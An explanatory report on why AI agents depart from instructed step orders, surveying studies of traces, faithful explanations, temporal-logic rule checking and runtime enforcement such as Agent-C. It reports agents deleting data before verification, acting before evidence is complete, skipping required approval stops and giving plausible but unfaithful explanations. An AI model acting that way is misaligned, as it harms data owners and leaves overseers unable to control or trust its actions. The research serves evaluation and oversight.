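# Why AI agents take steps in unexpected orders, and how far logs and explanations reveal the reasons

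## What does it mean to say that an agent cannot explain its actions?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task is done. Companies use agents to write and test software, search the web, handle bookings and change database records. One task can take hundreds of actions, and the model decides their order as it works. Often a developer or user has written down an order beforehand, called the *instructed plan*, and the agent follows a different one.

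People who say that an agent cannot explain its actions mostly mean that its explanations are hard to confirm. An agent that is asked why it took a step will nearly always give an answer, usually a fluent one. But the answer is text that the model generated, and nothing in the text guarantees that it names what led to the action.

### The agent loop

An agent has two parts. The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and returns text, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of coding agents, stresses that it never acts by itself. The acting falls to the *scaffold*, the ordinary software around the model, which many developers call a harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

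1. The scaffold assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, details such as the current folder, and the user's request.
2. The model produces some *written reasoning* (also called its chain of thought) and then a *tool call*, a structured request to run a command, read a file, query a database or change something.
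3. The scaffold runs the tool.
4. The scaffold adds the reasoning, the call and the tool's output to the end of the context and sends the whole thing back to the model.

The loop stops when the model returns a message with no tool call in it. One turn of the loop is a *step*, and the recorded sequence of steps in one run is a *trace*. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a run as τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), where s is the agent's internal state at a step, a the action it takes and o what it observes in return. Since the context normally only grows, each action can depend on everything that came before it. (When the context gets too long, Codex swaps it for a shorter stand-in.)

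This loop does not have to contain a plan. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a research prototype whose context consists of the standing instructions, the task and a memory of the tools already run, with their outputs, but no list of next steps.

Some products let the agent keep a written task list. Codex has a tool with which the model can write down tasks and tick them off, but *Codex CLI v0.152.0* (2026), a blog post on the release of 1 September 2026, reports that this tool is now off unless the user enables it. Anthropic's Claude Code supplies its to-do tools by default only on Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models; according to its documentation, newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. Codex's list is mainly a display for the user. The model may take account of the list, since it is in the context, but the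 tool does not force the model to follow it. Reading the scaffold's code cannot establish whether the model also carries something like a plan in its internal computations.

### Five jobs and 120 orders

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database table to a new one. The agent has five jobs: back up the database, migrate the records, check that the row counts match, delete the old table, and update the documentation.

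Some of these jobs must wait for others. The backup must come before the migration, so that there is something to restore if the migration goes wrong. The check counts migrated records, so it must come after the migration, and the deletion must wait for the check. Each of these requirements is an *ordering constraint*. Together they form a partial order, which fixes the sequence of some pairs of jobs and leaves other pairs open. The documentation can be done at any point.

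Five jobs can be done in 5! = 120 orders. The four database jobs must follow one fixed sequence, but the documentation can go before it, after it, or in any of the three gaps inside it, so 5 of the 120 orders are acceptable. If the instructed plan is a numbered list with the documentation at the end, one order matches the list exactly, four depart from it without breaking a constraint, and the other 115 break at least one constraint.

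A developer who watches the agent can be surprised in quite different ways. Say the request never mentioned when to do the documentation, the developer assumed it would come last, and the agent did it first. The order is unforeseen but acceptable, and the only thing wrong was the developer's guess. If the numbered list did put the documentation last and the agent still did it first, the agent departed from an instruction, harmlessly as far as the database goes. (The developer may have had a reason that never made it onto the list, for instance that colleagues would read about a new table before it existed. Calling a departure harmless assumes that the list of constraints is complete.)

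Deleting the old table before checking the row counts can lose data. If the migration silently dropped 2,000 customers, their records are now missing from the live database, and the company has to restore them from the backup. If the agent also left the backup until last, the records are lost permanently. The same violation does no damage when the migration copies every row, so a good outcome is weak evidence that the order was right.

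Evaluation tools can fail to distinguish these cases. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that scoring a trace against one "ideal" reference trace can penalise different but valid strategies. In the database example, such a scorer would mark down four of the five acceptable orders. A developer can avoid this by writing the constraints as formal rules and having a program check each trace against them.

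### Record, stated reason and cause

In the run where the agent deleted the table too early, the *record* is a trace with a delete command at 14:02 and a row-count query at 14:03. The agent's *stated reason*, written just before the delete command, was that the migration had finished without errors and the old table was no longer needed. The *cause* is whatever made the model produce a delete command at that point instead of a count query. The migration tool's output may have ended with a notice that the old table could now be dropped. The model may have seen thousands of scripts in training in which a deletion directly follows a migration. Or the scaffold may have cut the instruction to check first when it shortened the context. All of these are compatible with the same record and stated reason.

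How far a record narrows down the possible reasons for an action depends on what it contains. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) considers a log that records only that an action occurred, when it occurred, and whether the agent had permission. Such a log can show an investigator that the agent sent something, but not whether the content came from a source that should have stayed sealed off. A more detailed trace helps identify the source but still doesn't settle why the agent acted. In an example from *Making Software Meaningful* (2026), an agent sends an email, and it is unclear whether the user endorsed it or the agent inferred the user's wish from indirect evidence. The user was away at the time, and the agent itself produced most of the record that an investigator would have to rely on.

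An agent can state its reasons before an action, in written reasoning, or afterwards, in an *after-the-fact explanation* given when someone asks. Chaduvula and colleagues treat written reasoning as self-report, which can differ from what actually drives the agent's behaviour, especially when tool results or changes to memory dominate what follows. They recommend matching each stated intention with its tool call and result to reveal gaps between what the agent said and what it did. This check is useful because it would catch an agent that said it would count a table's rows and then deleted the table. But it would miss the agent in the example, which wrote that the table was no longer needed and then deleted it, because its words and actions agreed.

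### Why A before B?

Deleting the old table was part of the agent's job, so a developer looking at that trace wants to know why the deletion came *before* the check.

Questions of this form are *contrastive*, meaning they ask why one thing happened rather than another. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) draws on a survey of more than 250 works in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to argue that most why-questions are contrastive, even when the questioner leaves the alternative unspoken. People ask them when something surprises them, and the alternative is what they expected. In his example, a program labels a picture as a crow. If someone wonders why it didn't label the picture as a magpie, pointing to the beak and feathers is a poor answer, since magpies have those too. The colour of the plumage is a better one.

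Miller builds on a condition from the philosopher Peter Lipton. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's not happening. Temple held that "why P rather than Q?" means the same as "why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that the second question requires full accounts of both P and not-Q, while the contrastive question asks only for the difference between them. The contrastive question therefore takes much less work to answer when a trace has several hundred steps.

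The condition also rules out the agent's stated reason, that the old table was no longer needed. This may explain why the agent deleted the table at some point, but it would apply equally in a run where the agent checked first. An answer to the developer's question has to name something that would have had to be different for the check to come first. The line at the end of the migration output is a candidate, which the developer can test by removing it and rerunning the agent from that point.

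Miller separates this from a second form, "why P here but Q there?", in which both P and Q happened. This question often comes up with agents, because the same request can lead an agent to handle documentation first on Monday and last on Tuesday. Comparing the two traces helps, though the difference may be due only to randomness in how models select words.

People were asking about the order of a program's actions before language-model agents existed. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) studied automated planners, programs that derive a sequence of actions from an explicit description of what each action requires and changes. They showed plans from three scenarios to 15 people and collected 168 questions. Ten were about why one action came before or after another, while the largest group, 75, were about why an action was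 in the plan at all. To answer a question, they add the questioner's alternative as a constraint ("B before A"), have the planner solve the problem again, and compare the two plans.

This shows the questioner how a plan with B first would have compared. The comparison may or may not justify the planner's order, but it does not reveal how the planner arrived at it. Krarup and colleagues say explicitly that their explanations cannot directly address the planning process. That limitation is tolerable for a planner because anyone can inspect its description of the actions, but a language-model agent may have no such description. A developer could still force the check to come first, rerun the job and find that everything works. The developer would then know that the agent's order was unnecessary, but not where it came from.

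### Faithful explanations

A *faithful explanation* names the factors that actually produced the action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires the explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. By that standard, an agent that correctly blamed the line in the migration output would not have explained its action faithfully if the missing instruction had also mattered.

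*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a standard that is easier to measure. A faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In the test, an observer sees the model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's output on a slightly altered question. If predictions are systematically better with the explanation, then the explanation contains information about the model.

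An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose an agent says it does documentation first because that is the safest job, but it actually starts with whichever file is listed first in the folder, which is usually the documentation. An observer who believed the explanation would predict the agent's next ten runs fairly well. The prediction test would expose the error only if someone included a folder that listed a different file first. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) makes the general point that the same explanation may count as faithful under one formal criterion and unfaithful under another, so anyone reporting a rate of faithfulness needs to state which test they used.

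*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes the prompt, the decision and the explanation from hidden factors, including the training data, the model's tendencies and the randomness in its output. These hidden factors can influence both the decision and the explanation, so a model can act on a bias and give a plausible justification that omits it. Nobody outside the model can observe the hidden factors directly, but an experimenter can make a single change to the prompt and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the change to the prompt was a cause, and a faithful explanation of the new decision should mention it.

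For the database agent, Δ would be the line about dropping the table. If the deletion comes before the check in runs that contain the line and after it in runs that don't, an explanation that never mentions the line is unfaithful. Many experiments on written reasoning have this design. They can show that an explanation left something out, but not that it is complete, because they test only the factors that the experimenter thought to vary.

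### Why methods for single predictions do not carry over

Most of the tools researchers had for explaining AI systems well before agents arrived explain one output at a time. *Feature attribution* scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. It works decently on some problems. Chaduvula and colleagues applied it to a simple classifier that sorts job advertisements into IT and non-IT, and the ranking of influential words stayed fairly stable when they perturbed the data (a rank correlation of 0.86, against 0.61 for a small neural network).

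Feature attribution scores leave out an action's place in the agent's sequence of steps. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, note that feature attribution may reveal what influenced the choice of one action, but not how the action contributes to the longer-term goal or how the agent expects to deal with the consequences. For example, a high score on the word "backup" in the instructions would explain why the agent ran the backup command, but would not show that it did so before the migration so that someone could undo the migration. Planning researchers have long represented such dependencies explicitly, as causal links between the steps of a plan.

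SHAP, a widely used attribution method, also runs into a mathematical obstacle with agents. It calculates the contribution of each of n parts by comparing results over all 2ⁿ combinations of parts present or absent. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's components depend on one another so strictly that most of these combinations are undefined or fail trivially. Steps depend on one another in the same way. For example, a row-count check has nothing to count if no migration came before it. Zhu and colleagues also describe errors that surface late, where a mistake at step t constrains the reasoning at t+2 and the choice of tool at t+4 but causes no visible failure until t+7. Even a good explanation of the action at t+7 would not lead anyone back to the mistake.

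Chaduvula and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches on simulated airline customer-service tasks. A language model read the traces and labelled each run for six kinds of fault, such as losing track of the current state of a booking. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict success from the labels and applied SHAP to that model. This produced a sensible ranking of faults across all the runs, but the ranking described the statistical model and could not identify why any particular run failed. The labels were more informative because they point to a place in a trace. The agent had lost track of state in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. However, this is a correlation over 50 tasks, and nobody reran the failed runs with the fault fixed to see whether they would succeed.

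## When is an order of steps wrong, and how often do agents get it wrong?

An order of steps is wrong when it breaks an ordering constraint. Some constraints follow from the nature of the job, as in the database example. Others come from company policy or the law, such as a shop's requirement to confirm who a customer is before opening an order. A few exist only in one customer's request. Researchers measure how often agents break these constraints by writing them in a form that a program can check against thousands of traces.

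### Writing an order as a rule

The usual notation is *linear temporal logic*, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs. It adds operators about time to ordinary logic. G φ means that φ holds at every step from now on, and F φ means that φ holds at some step from now on. φ W ψ ("weak until") means that φ holds at every step until ψ holds, or to the end if ψ never holds. Agent runs end, so researchers use a version for finite traces, LTLf.

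Three rules cover the database job:

- ¬migrate W backup: no migration until a backup has run.
- ¬delete W check: no deletion until a check has run.
- G(migrate → F check): a check follows every migration at some point.

Suppose the agent backs up, migrates, deletes the old table and only then counts the rows. This order satisfies the first rule and also the third, since the check comes eventually, but it breaks the second at the deletion. If the agent does each job exactly once, the five good orders satisfy all three rules, and the other 115 break at least one.

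Real agents repeat steps, so a rule about order has to specify which occurrence of a step it means. An agent might count the rows before migrating, to have a baseline, then migrate, delete the old table and count again. This run satisfies all three rules because a check came before the deletion, but the agent deleted the table without checking the migration. The rule G(migrate → (¬delete W check)) catches this error because it forbids deletion after each migration until the agent has run a new check.

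Businesses checked order in this way long before agents existed. In *process mining*, analysts compare a company's event logs with the workflow it prescribed, and in 2007 a framework called DECLARE let them state the workflow as LTLf constraints. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) adapts the approach to agents, treating each tool call as an event with a name, arguments, a result and a position in the trace.

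### Scoring a whole procedure

In AgentLTL, a procedure is a set of constraints, each with a weight w. The compliance score of a trace is one minus the weighted share of constraints that it violates:

C = 1 − (Σ w of violated constraints) / (Σ w of all constraints)

The constraints fall into six layers. The table's last column gives the share of checks that the seven tested models passed without intervention, from the worst model to the best.

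| Layer | What it checks | Weight | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | The agent took the prescribed branch and avoided the forbidden one | 2.0 | 65.2–100% |
| Arguments from the prompt | Calls used the values given in the instructions | 1.5 | 74.1–100% |
| Global sequence | The calls appear in the full prescribed order | 4.0 | 11.1–68.6% |
| Pair order | One particular call came before another | 3.0 | 14.4–80.5% |
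| Call counts | Each tool ran the required number of times | 3.0 | 86.4–98.3% |
| Exact arguments | All arguments match, including values computed earlier | 1.0 | 68.1–99.6% |

If the database job has one global-sequence rule with a weight of 4 and three pair rules with a weight of 3 each, the total weight is 13. Deleting before checking breaks the sequence rule and one pair rule, so the score is 1 − 7/13, or about 0.46. The weights are a choice, and Elkoussy and Perez set the one for exact arguments low because a single arithmetic slip early in a run would otherwise fail every later check that depends on it.

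Their benchmark has twelve workflow templates, built from arithmetic tools with uninformative names. In one template, the agent fetches a list of numbers, sends each even number to one tool and each odd number to another, and adds up the results with a third. The prompt spells out the procedure. A program follows the same procedure to produce a reference trace of 2 to 50 calls, then derives the constraints from that trace. Each model ran every template six times at each of five difficulty levels, for a total of 360 runs per setting.

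Global sequence was the weakest layer for all seven models, partly because one misplaced call fails the whole sequence. But pair order, which doesn't have this problem, was the second weakest for all of them. The models mostly called the right tools the right number of times but in the wrong order.

Taking steps out of order often had very little effect on the result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15.3% of the global-sequence checks but still gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs. The tools keep no state between calls, so an agent can rearrange independent calls without changing the outcome. Elkoussy and Perez mention agents that batched calls the procedure required one at a time. Qwen3-Next-80B had the best global-sequence score of the seven models, yet only 43.3% of its answers were correct. The table therefore doesn't measure how often agents make harmful mistakes, and it doesn't show whether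 the same models take more care with a database they can damage.

### The same answer, with and without evidence

Skipping a step can also leave the result unchanged. Elkoussy and Perez compare two runs of an agent that answers questions about a code repository. In the first, the agent searches the repository, reads a file and then answers. In the second, it gives the same answer without looking anything up. A grader that checks only the answers marks both correct.

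The first run follows three rules that the second breaks: the agent must search before answering, it must read a file, and every file or function named in its answer must appear in some tool result. The second agent's answer came from the model's training, so if someone had moved the function since then, the agent would still have given the old location.

The third rule is hard to apply well. Elkoussy and Perez tested it on 160 questions about where a function or class is defined, across 16 public Python repositories. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7% of runs, and all of those answers failed the rule. This result probably overstates the problem, because a name had to appear in a file the agent had opened, and seeing it in a folder listing didn't count. The rule is lenient on refusals, however, which pass automatically because they name nothing. Accuracy fell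 from 52.0% on popular repositories to 24.0% on obscure ones, which is better evidence that the models answered from memory, although the two groups may also differ in size and complexity.

### A return and an exchange that exclude each other

The database constraints apply regardless of what the owner prefers, but in other jobs the right order depends on what someone wants. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) discuss an example in *PrefixGuard*, taken from τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers.

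In retail task 27, a customer wants to return a hose and a backpack from a delivered order and exchange hiking boots from the same order for a waterproof version. If the shop cannot do both, the customer prefers the exchange. The shop accepts returns and exchanges only for orders whose status is "delivered". Accepting either one changes the status, and the agent has no tool to change it back, so whichever request goes through first makes the other fail.

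| | Agent using GPT-4.1 | Agent using o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| First request | Return, accepted at step 11 | Exchange, accepted at step 13 |
| Second request | Exchange, rejected at step 12 | Return, rejected at step 16 |
| Customer's preferred outcome | Not met | Met |
| Benchmark's final verdict | Failure | Success |

Two ordering rules describe the conflict. One forbids an exchange attempt after an accepted return, written ¬F(return accepted ∧ X F exchange attempted), where X means "at the next step". The other forbids a return attempt after an accepted exchange. Each run breaks one rule and keeps the other, so the two have equal violation counts. Both runs also passed the benchmark's check that the agent made the expected calls, since a rejected exchange is still an exchange call. Only a third requirement, F(exchange accepted), separates the runs, and it comes from the customer's stated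 preference.

The shop's policy allows the agent to do the return first, and that would have been the right order for a customer who cared more about the hose. A developer therefore could not have built "exchange before return" into the agent, and a program that checks the trace needs the customer's request as well as the shop's policy.

Huang and colleagues found this pair by looking for rejected calls, so it illustrates how the mistake happens but not how common it is. To measure how common it is, they checked 359 retail runs against five rules from the shop's policies, on matters such as order status, stock and where refunds may go. They found at least one violation in 19 of the 94 failed runs and in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. Of these, 11 failures and 12 successes violated the order-status rule, the one at issue in task 27. In five of the 21 successes,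 the shop's software had not rejected any call, so the tools allowed something the written policy forbade.

They also found a link between order and failure in τ²-Bench more widely. Agents made a change before looking up any details in 34.5% of failed test runs and 9.3% of successful ones. However, the step labels are rough. A trained model sorted the steps into groups, and the group counted as "changes" also contained a test of whether a phone could send picture messages, which changes nothing.

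### Acting too early and skipping steps

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured a more general ordering mistake, acting before establishing that the action is justified. In its example, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge, C2. The agent must first establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right. Looking up a different charge, C1, does not establish these facts, even though it is also for $49.99. An agent that skips these checks can refund the correct charge only by luck.

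Lin and colleagues' benchmark has 656 cases in six fields, including customer service, infrastructure and healthcare. In 86 of them, the model only judges whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action. In the other 570, it must use tools, and a program compares the trace with a list of required evidence that the model never sees. They tested five models, each in two scaffolds, and ran every case three times.

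In 131 cases, the correct response was to gather the evidence and then take exactly one action. Agents acted before the evidence was complete in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs in which they attempted an action, depending on the model and scaffold. Agents that waited until the evidence was complete got the action right at least 93.2% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and scaffold, and 83.3% of the time in the tenth.

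The models could generally recognise a justified action when asked directly. Lin and colleagues turned the single-action cases into judgement questions and tested three of the combinations on them. All three got at least 95% right, but as agents they succeeded in at most 52% of the same cases. Judging a proposed action is easier because the model doesn't have to decide what to look up or when it has enough information.

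In a further experiment on 43 cases, the researchers made one decisive record unavailable. Three of the combinations still acted in about half of these runs (46.5% to 53.5%). In 65 of the 66 runs where the agent acted, it had called the tool that should have supplied the record at some point, so failure to look for the record was rarely the problem.

Changing the scaffold can replace one mistake with another. When Lin and colleagues moved the model GLM-5.2 from its usual scaffold to a shared one, its rate of acting too early fell from 0.66 to 0.29, but its rate of never acting rose from 0.01 to 0.37. A low rate of acting too early therefore does not prove that an agent judges order well.

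These figures depend on the researchers' view of what evidence each action needs, and a sensible clerk might sometimes manage with less. But they don't depend on agents following one preferred sequence. In 132 of the cases, agents had to take several actions, in any order that respected the dependencies, and they succeeded in only 34.1% to 65.9% of those cases.

Coding agents skip steps even when a user has numbered them. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 16 programming scenarios, some based on interviews with programmers about their recent work and others on anonymised usage data. Each scenario sets out instructions and points where the agent should stop for approval. A language model plays the user twice in each scenario, once neutrally and once rudely, which gives 32 runs per agent. Another language model then reviews the trace of each run.

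According to at least 15 of the 32 reviews of the agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it skipped or merged steps, edited or tested before approval, or continued past a required stop. In one case it jumped from step 2 to step 8. It passed the objective checks, such as tests and searches for the expected change, in 23 of the 32 runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash was less strict than DeepSeek V4 Pro about stopping between steps, which, according to the reviews, helped it finish more work within the time limit. Their overall scores were nearly identical.

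The AgentLens numbers are less certain than the others because they come from a language model's reading of long traces. Podivilov and colleagues have not published a study of how well the model's reviews agree with human ones. When they had two models judge the same pairs of runs, the models picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. "Merged steps" are also harder to verify in a trace than a jump from step 2 to step 8, because the label leaves more room for interpretation.

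### Enforcing an order instead of explaining it

A developer can stop an agent from deleting tables too early even without finding out why it does so. The scaffold runs the tools, so it can check each call against the rules and block any that break them.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, a system of this kind. In one of their test cases, a customer asks to return a camera and gives an order number. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity first. An agent running under an older safeguard, in which a second language model judges whether the agent follows the policy, immediately opened the order and disclosed its details.

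The Agent-C rule requires the agent to look up the user by email before any call that opens an order. The lookup must succeed, and the user it returns must own the order. Without the last condition, customers could identify themselves honestly and then read someone else's order.

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace so far and passes the extended trace and the rules to a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The solver checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call before it runs and has the model generate another. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the context and the run continues.

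This works well for rules about what must come *before* a call, because any violation happens when the agent makes the call. A rule about what must come *after*, such as closing every file the agent opens, can't be broken until the run ends. If the agent stops without following such a rule, Agent-C can only mark the run as ending in error.

On simulated retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% follows from the design, since Kamath and colleagues prove that the system blocks every call that violates the written rules, assuming that no other process changes the shop's data in the meantime. Task success also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. They count a task as successful only if the agent also complied with the policy, so part of the gain may come from tasks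 that the unrestricted agents had completed by breaking it.

Enforcement had a less favourable effect in AgentLTL. In its block-and-warn setting, the scaffold blocks a call that breaks a rule and returns the reason, but allows the call if the model's next call is identical. Models repeated the call in about 1% of global-sequence violations. Pass rates for global sequence rose in all seven models, and overall compliance rose in five.

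Accuracy rose by about two percentage points on average, but only two of the seven models improved. Gemma-4-31B went from 50.8% to 91.1% correct and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 55.6% to 78.6%, while the other five got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had been reaching correct answers in the wrong order, fell from 94.4% to 71.1%. A stricter setting, which ended a run after repeated violations of the same rule, gave the lowest accuracy of the three settings for five of the seven models.

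The difference is probably due to how much the rules prescribe. Agent-C's rules set a few preconditions and leave most orders open. AgentLTL's rules come from a complete reference trace, so they also interrupt agents taking another route to the right answer. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and Elkoussy and Perez say they have no principled account of when enforcement helps. They also warn that refusing a call halfway through a transaction can itself cause harm, for example if the scaffold blocks a payment into one account after the agent has taken the money from another.

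Developers can also train a model to follow an order. Elkoussy and Perez used the compliance score as half of the reward when training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short examples. The model's accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 13.4% to 57.2% and its compliance score from 0.562 to 0.775, while its average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The rest of the reward was for correct answers and closeness to a reference trace, so these gains cannot be attributed to the ordering rules alone.

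Neither method reveals why the agent preferred the wrong order, but for many purposes that is acceptable. If the scaffold blocks a table's deletion until a row count succeeds, the owner's records are protected from early deletion whatever the agent's reasons. However, the tendency that produced the early deletion may remain, and it can affect jobs that no rule covers.

### Orderings that nobody thought of

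Checking against rules finds only the orderings that someone thought to forbid. In the retail study, Huang and colleagues derived their five rules by reading the 94 failed runs, yet 75 of those runs broke none of the rules, though many may have failed for reasons unrelated to order. A rule can also be wrong, and an agent that follows it perfectly still gets a perfect score.

One reply is that a rule covers far more cases than its author pictured. Three rules exclude the 115 bad orders of the database job without anyone having to imagine each one. A broad rule such as "look up the details before changing anything" also applies to tasks created after the rule was written. But such rules help only with mistakes that fit a general pattern. The mistake in task 27 does not, because the right order depended on one customer's wishes.

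Another approach is to learn the warning signs from past runs. The main part of PrefixGuard is a small neural network that Huang and colleagues trained, without written rules, on traces labelled only as successes or failures. After each step, it estimates the risk that the run will soon fail. With the alarm set to go off in roughly 10% of successful runs, it caught an average of 56.1% to 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. How well it works on new tasks or with new agents is unknown.

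An alarm like this can flag a run that breaks no rule, but someone has to read the trace to find out whether the order of steps was the problem and, if so, which ordering was at fault. If they find a bad ordering, they can write a rule against it and check every old trace and future run against that rule. The rule can't prevent the first mistake, which may be irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of the customer records.

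## Why do agents depart from the order they were given?

The plan an agent is given is text in its context, and nothing in the basic loop forces the model to follow it. That explains how agents can depart from a plan, but not why they do so at particular points or why some models do it more than others. Researchers have proposed that habits from training, long contexts, rewards that depend only on the outcome, and chance also contribute. The evidence is much better for some of these causes than for others.

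### Eight versions of one plan

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 traces of agents fixing reported bugs in open-source software. The agents ran on SWE-agent, a scaffold whose standing instructions contain a four-phase plan: navigate the code to find the bug, reproduce it with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The study tested four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) under eight versions of this plan. Most of the bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in Python projects, and the rest from SWE-bench Pro, which is harder and less likely to overlap with the models' training data.

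A program assigned each action to a phase, and its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of two authors who labelled 320 actions by hand. To measure *plan order compliance* (POC), Liu and colleagues take the step at which each phase first occurs, list these step numbers in the order of the plan, and find the longest subsequence that increases:

POC = (length of the longest increasing subsequence) / (number of phases in the plan)

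In one of their runs, which didn't fix the bug, the agent ran a reproduction test at step 1, first navigated at step 5, patched at step 8 and validated at step 10. The plan put navigation before reproduction, so the first occurrences in plan order are 5, 1, 8, 10. The longest increasing subsequence has three members (1, 8, 10), so POC = 3/4.

This score is coarse. Skipping a phase lowers it as much as misplacing one, so an agent that navigates and then patches, but never tests, gets 2/4. An agent that validates its first patch, then writes a second and submits it untested can still get full marks, because only the first occurrence of each phase counts. Liu and colleagues therefore also measure the share of planned phases that occur at all, and they penalise phases the plan doesn't contain.

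Under the standard plan, Devstral-small nearly always went through the phases in order but added others, such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3 rarely added anything but often left phases out or changed their order, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least. The other seven versions had these effects:

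| Version of the plan | What the agents did | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Devstral-small mostly kept the standard order and GPT-5 mini kept part of it; the DeepSeek models mostly just navigated and patched | Fewer for all four models |
| Reproduction left out | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still did it in many runs | Fewer for all four |
| Validation left out | Some agents still validated | Far fewer for GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer for DeepSeek-V3 |
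| Existing tests added at the start and end | DeepSeek-V3 skipped many phases | Slightly fewer for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, a larger drop for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary added at the end | Little change in most models | Little change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch moved before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 often patched straight after navigating; Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first | Moderately fewer for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini; 196 instead of 191 for DeepSeek-V3 |
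| Standard plan repeated every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 complied more, the others about as much as before | More across the models |

DeepSeek-R1's results reveal little about plans because, when the instructions changed, it often wrote tool calls in a format the scaffold couldn't read. This happened in 349 runs without the reproduction phase and 413 runs with the added summary.

For Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, leaving the bug-reproduction phase out of the plan did more harm than removing the whole plan. Both models reproduced bugs by default when they had no plan, but did so less consistently when given a plan that omitted this phase. So the plan affected what they did, even though they did not follow it exactly.

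For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, runs that fixed the bug followed the standard plan more closely than runs that failed. DeepSeek-V3 showed no significant difference. GPT-5 mini's failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, probably because it stuck to the plan on the hardest bugs, but this difference was not significant either. On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average, but this comparison covers only 31 tasks.

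### Newer models

All four models date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind today's best models. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tested somewhat newer open-weight models in July and August 2026. The agents followed written business procedures for tasks such as classifying dangerous goods or checking a company's identity.

The small model Ministral 3 8B produced an average of 20 different sequences of tool calls per procedure, and 44 for one procedure, when its instructions contained the whole procedure. Its most common sequence accounted for 53% of the runs in which it called at least half of the expected tools. The larger models were more consistent, at 65% for DeepSeek V3.2, 70% for GLM 5 and 74% for Kimi K2.5. Part of this variation is legitimate, because some procedures branch and different cases need different steps. But even with the larger models, a supervisor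 could not have assumed that the next run would follow the same sequence as the last.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) checked 6,541 code changes by agents against the instruction files in 268 real-world repositories. The agents complied more often than not, but there was a sharp split between instructions they followed consistently and ones they essentially never followed. The study is not about the order of steps, but random lapses would have spread the failures more evenly across instructions, so chance is unlikely to explain them all.

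### Choosing each action from the current context

By step 40 of a run, the plan may be a few lines near the top of a context that also holds 39 steps of commands, file contents and error messages. The model produces its next action from all of this. If the latest tool result is a failed test, the model is likely to try to fix it, whatever step comes next in the plan.

Liu and colleagues suggest that these local decisions lead agents away from the plan, though they describe their account of causes as speculation. Schabert and Peters ran a relevant experiment. In its second condition, a server released each step of the procedure only after the agent had reported on the previous one. The share of runs in which agents called at least half of the expected tools rose from 76–95% to 95–99%, depending on the model. The most common sequence also became more common for all four models, but the increase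 was statistically clear only for DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 5.

Agents departed less when they had less to choose from, but the change also shortened the instructions and added guidance to each step, and Schabert and Peters can't separate these effects. Their measure of adherence counts which tools an agent called and ignores the order, so only the figures on common sequences are evidence about ordering.

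The context can also mislead an agent about time. An agent that counted a table's rows on Monday may assume on Thursday that the count is still current and not recount. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' decisions to call a tool again with people's judgements of whether they should. Even with timestamps on every message, no model scored above 65%, where guessing would score 50%. This is probably a minor cause of bad orderings, since it affects whether an agent repeats a step more than which step it takes first.

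### Workflows learned in training

A model trained on thousands of bug fixes may have a usual way of fixing bugs, which it follows regardless of its instructions. Liu and colleagues' no-plan condition is good evidence for such habits. The instructions contained no phases, yet most of Devstral-small's runs went through navigation, reproduction, patching and validation in that order.

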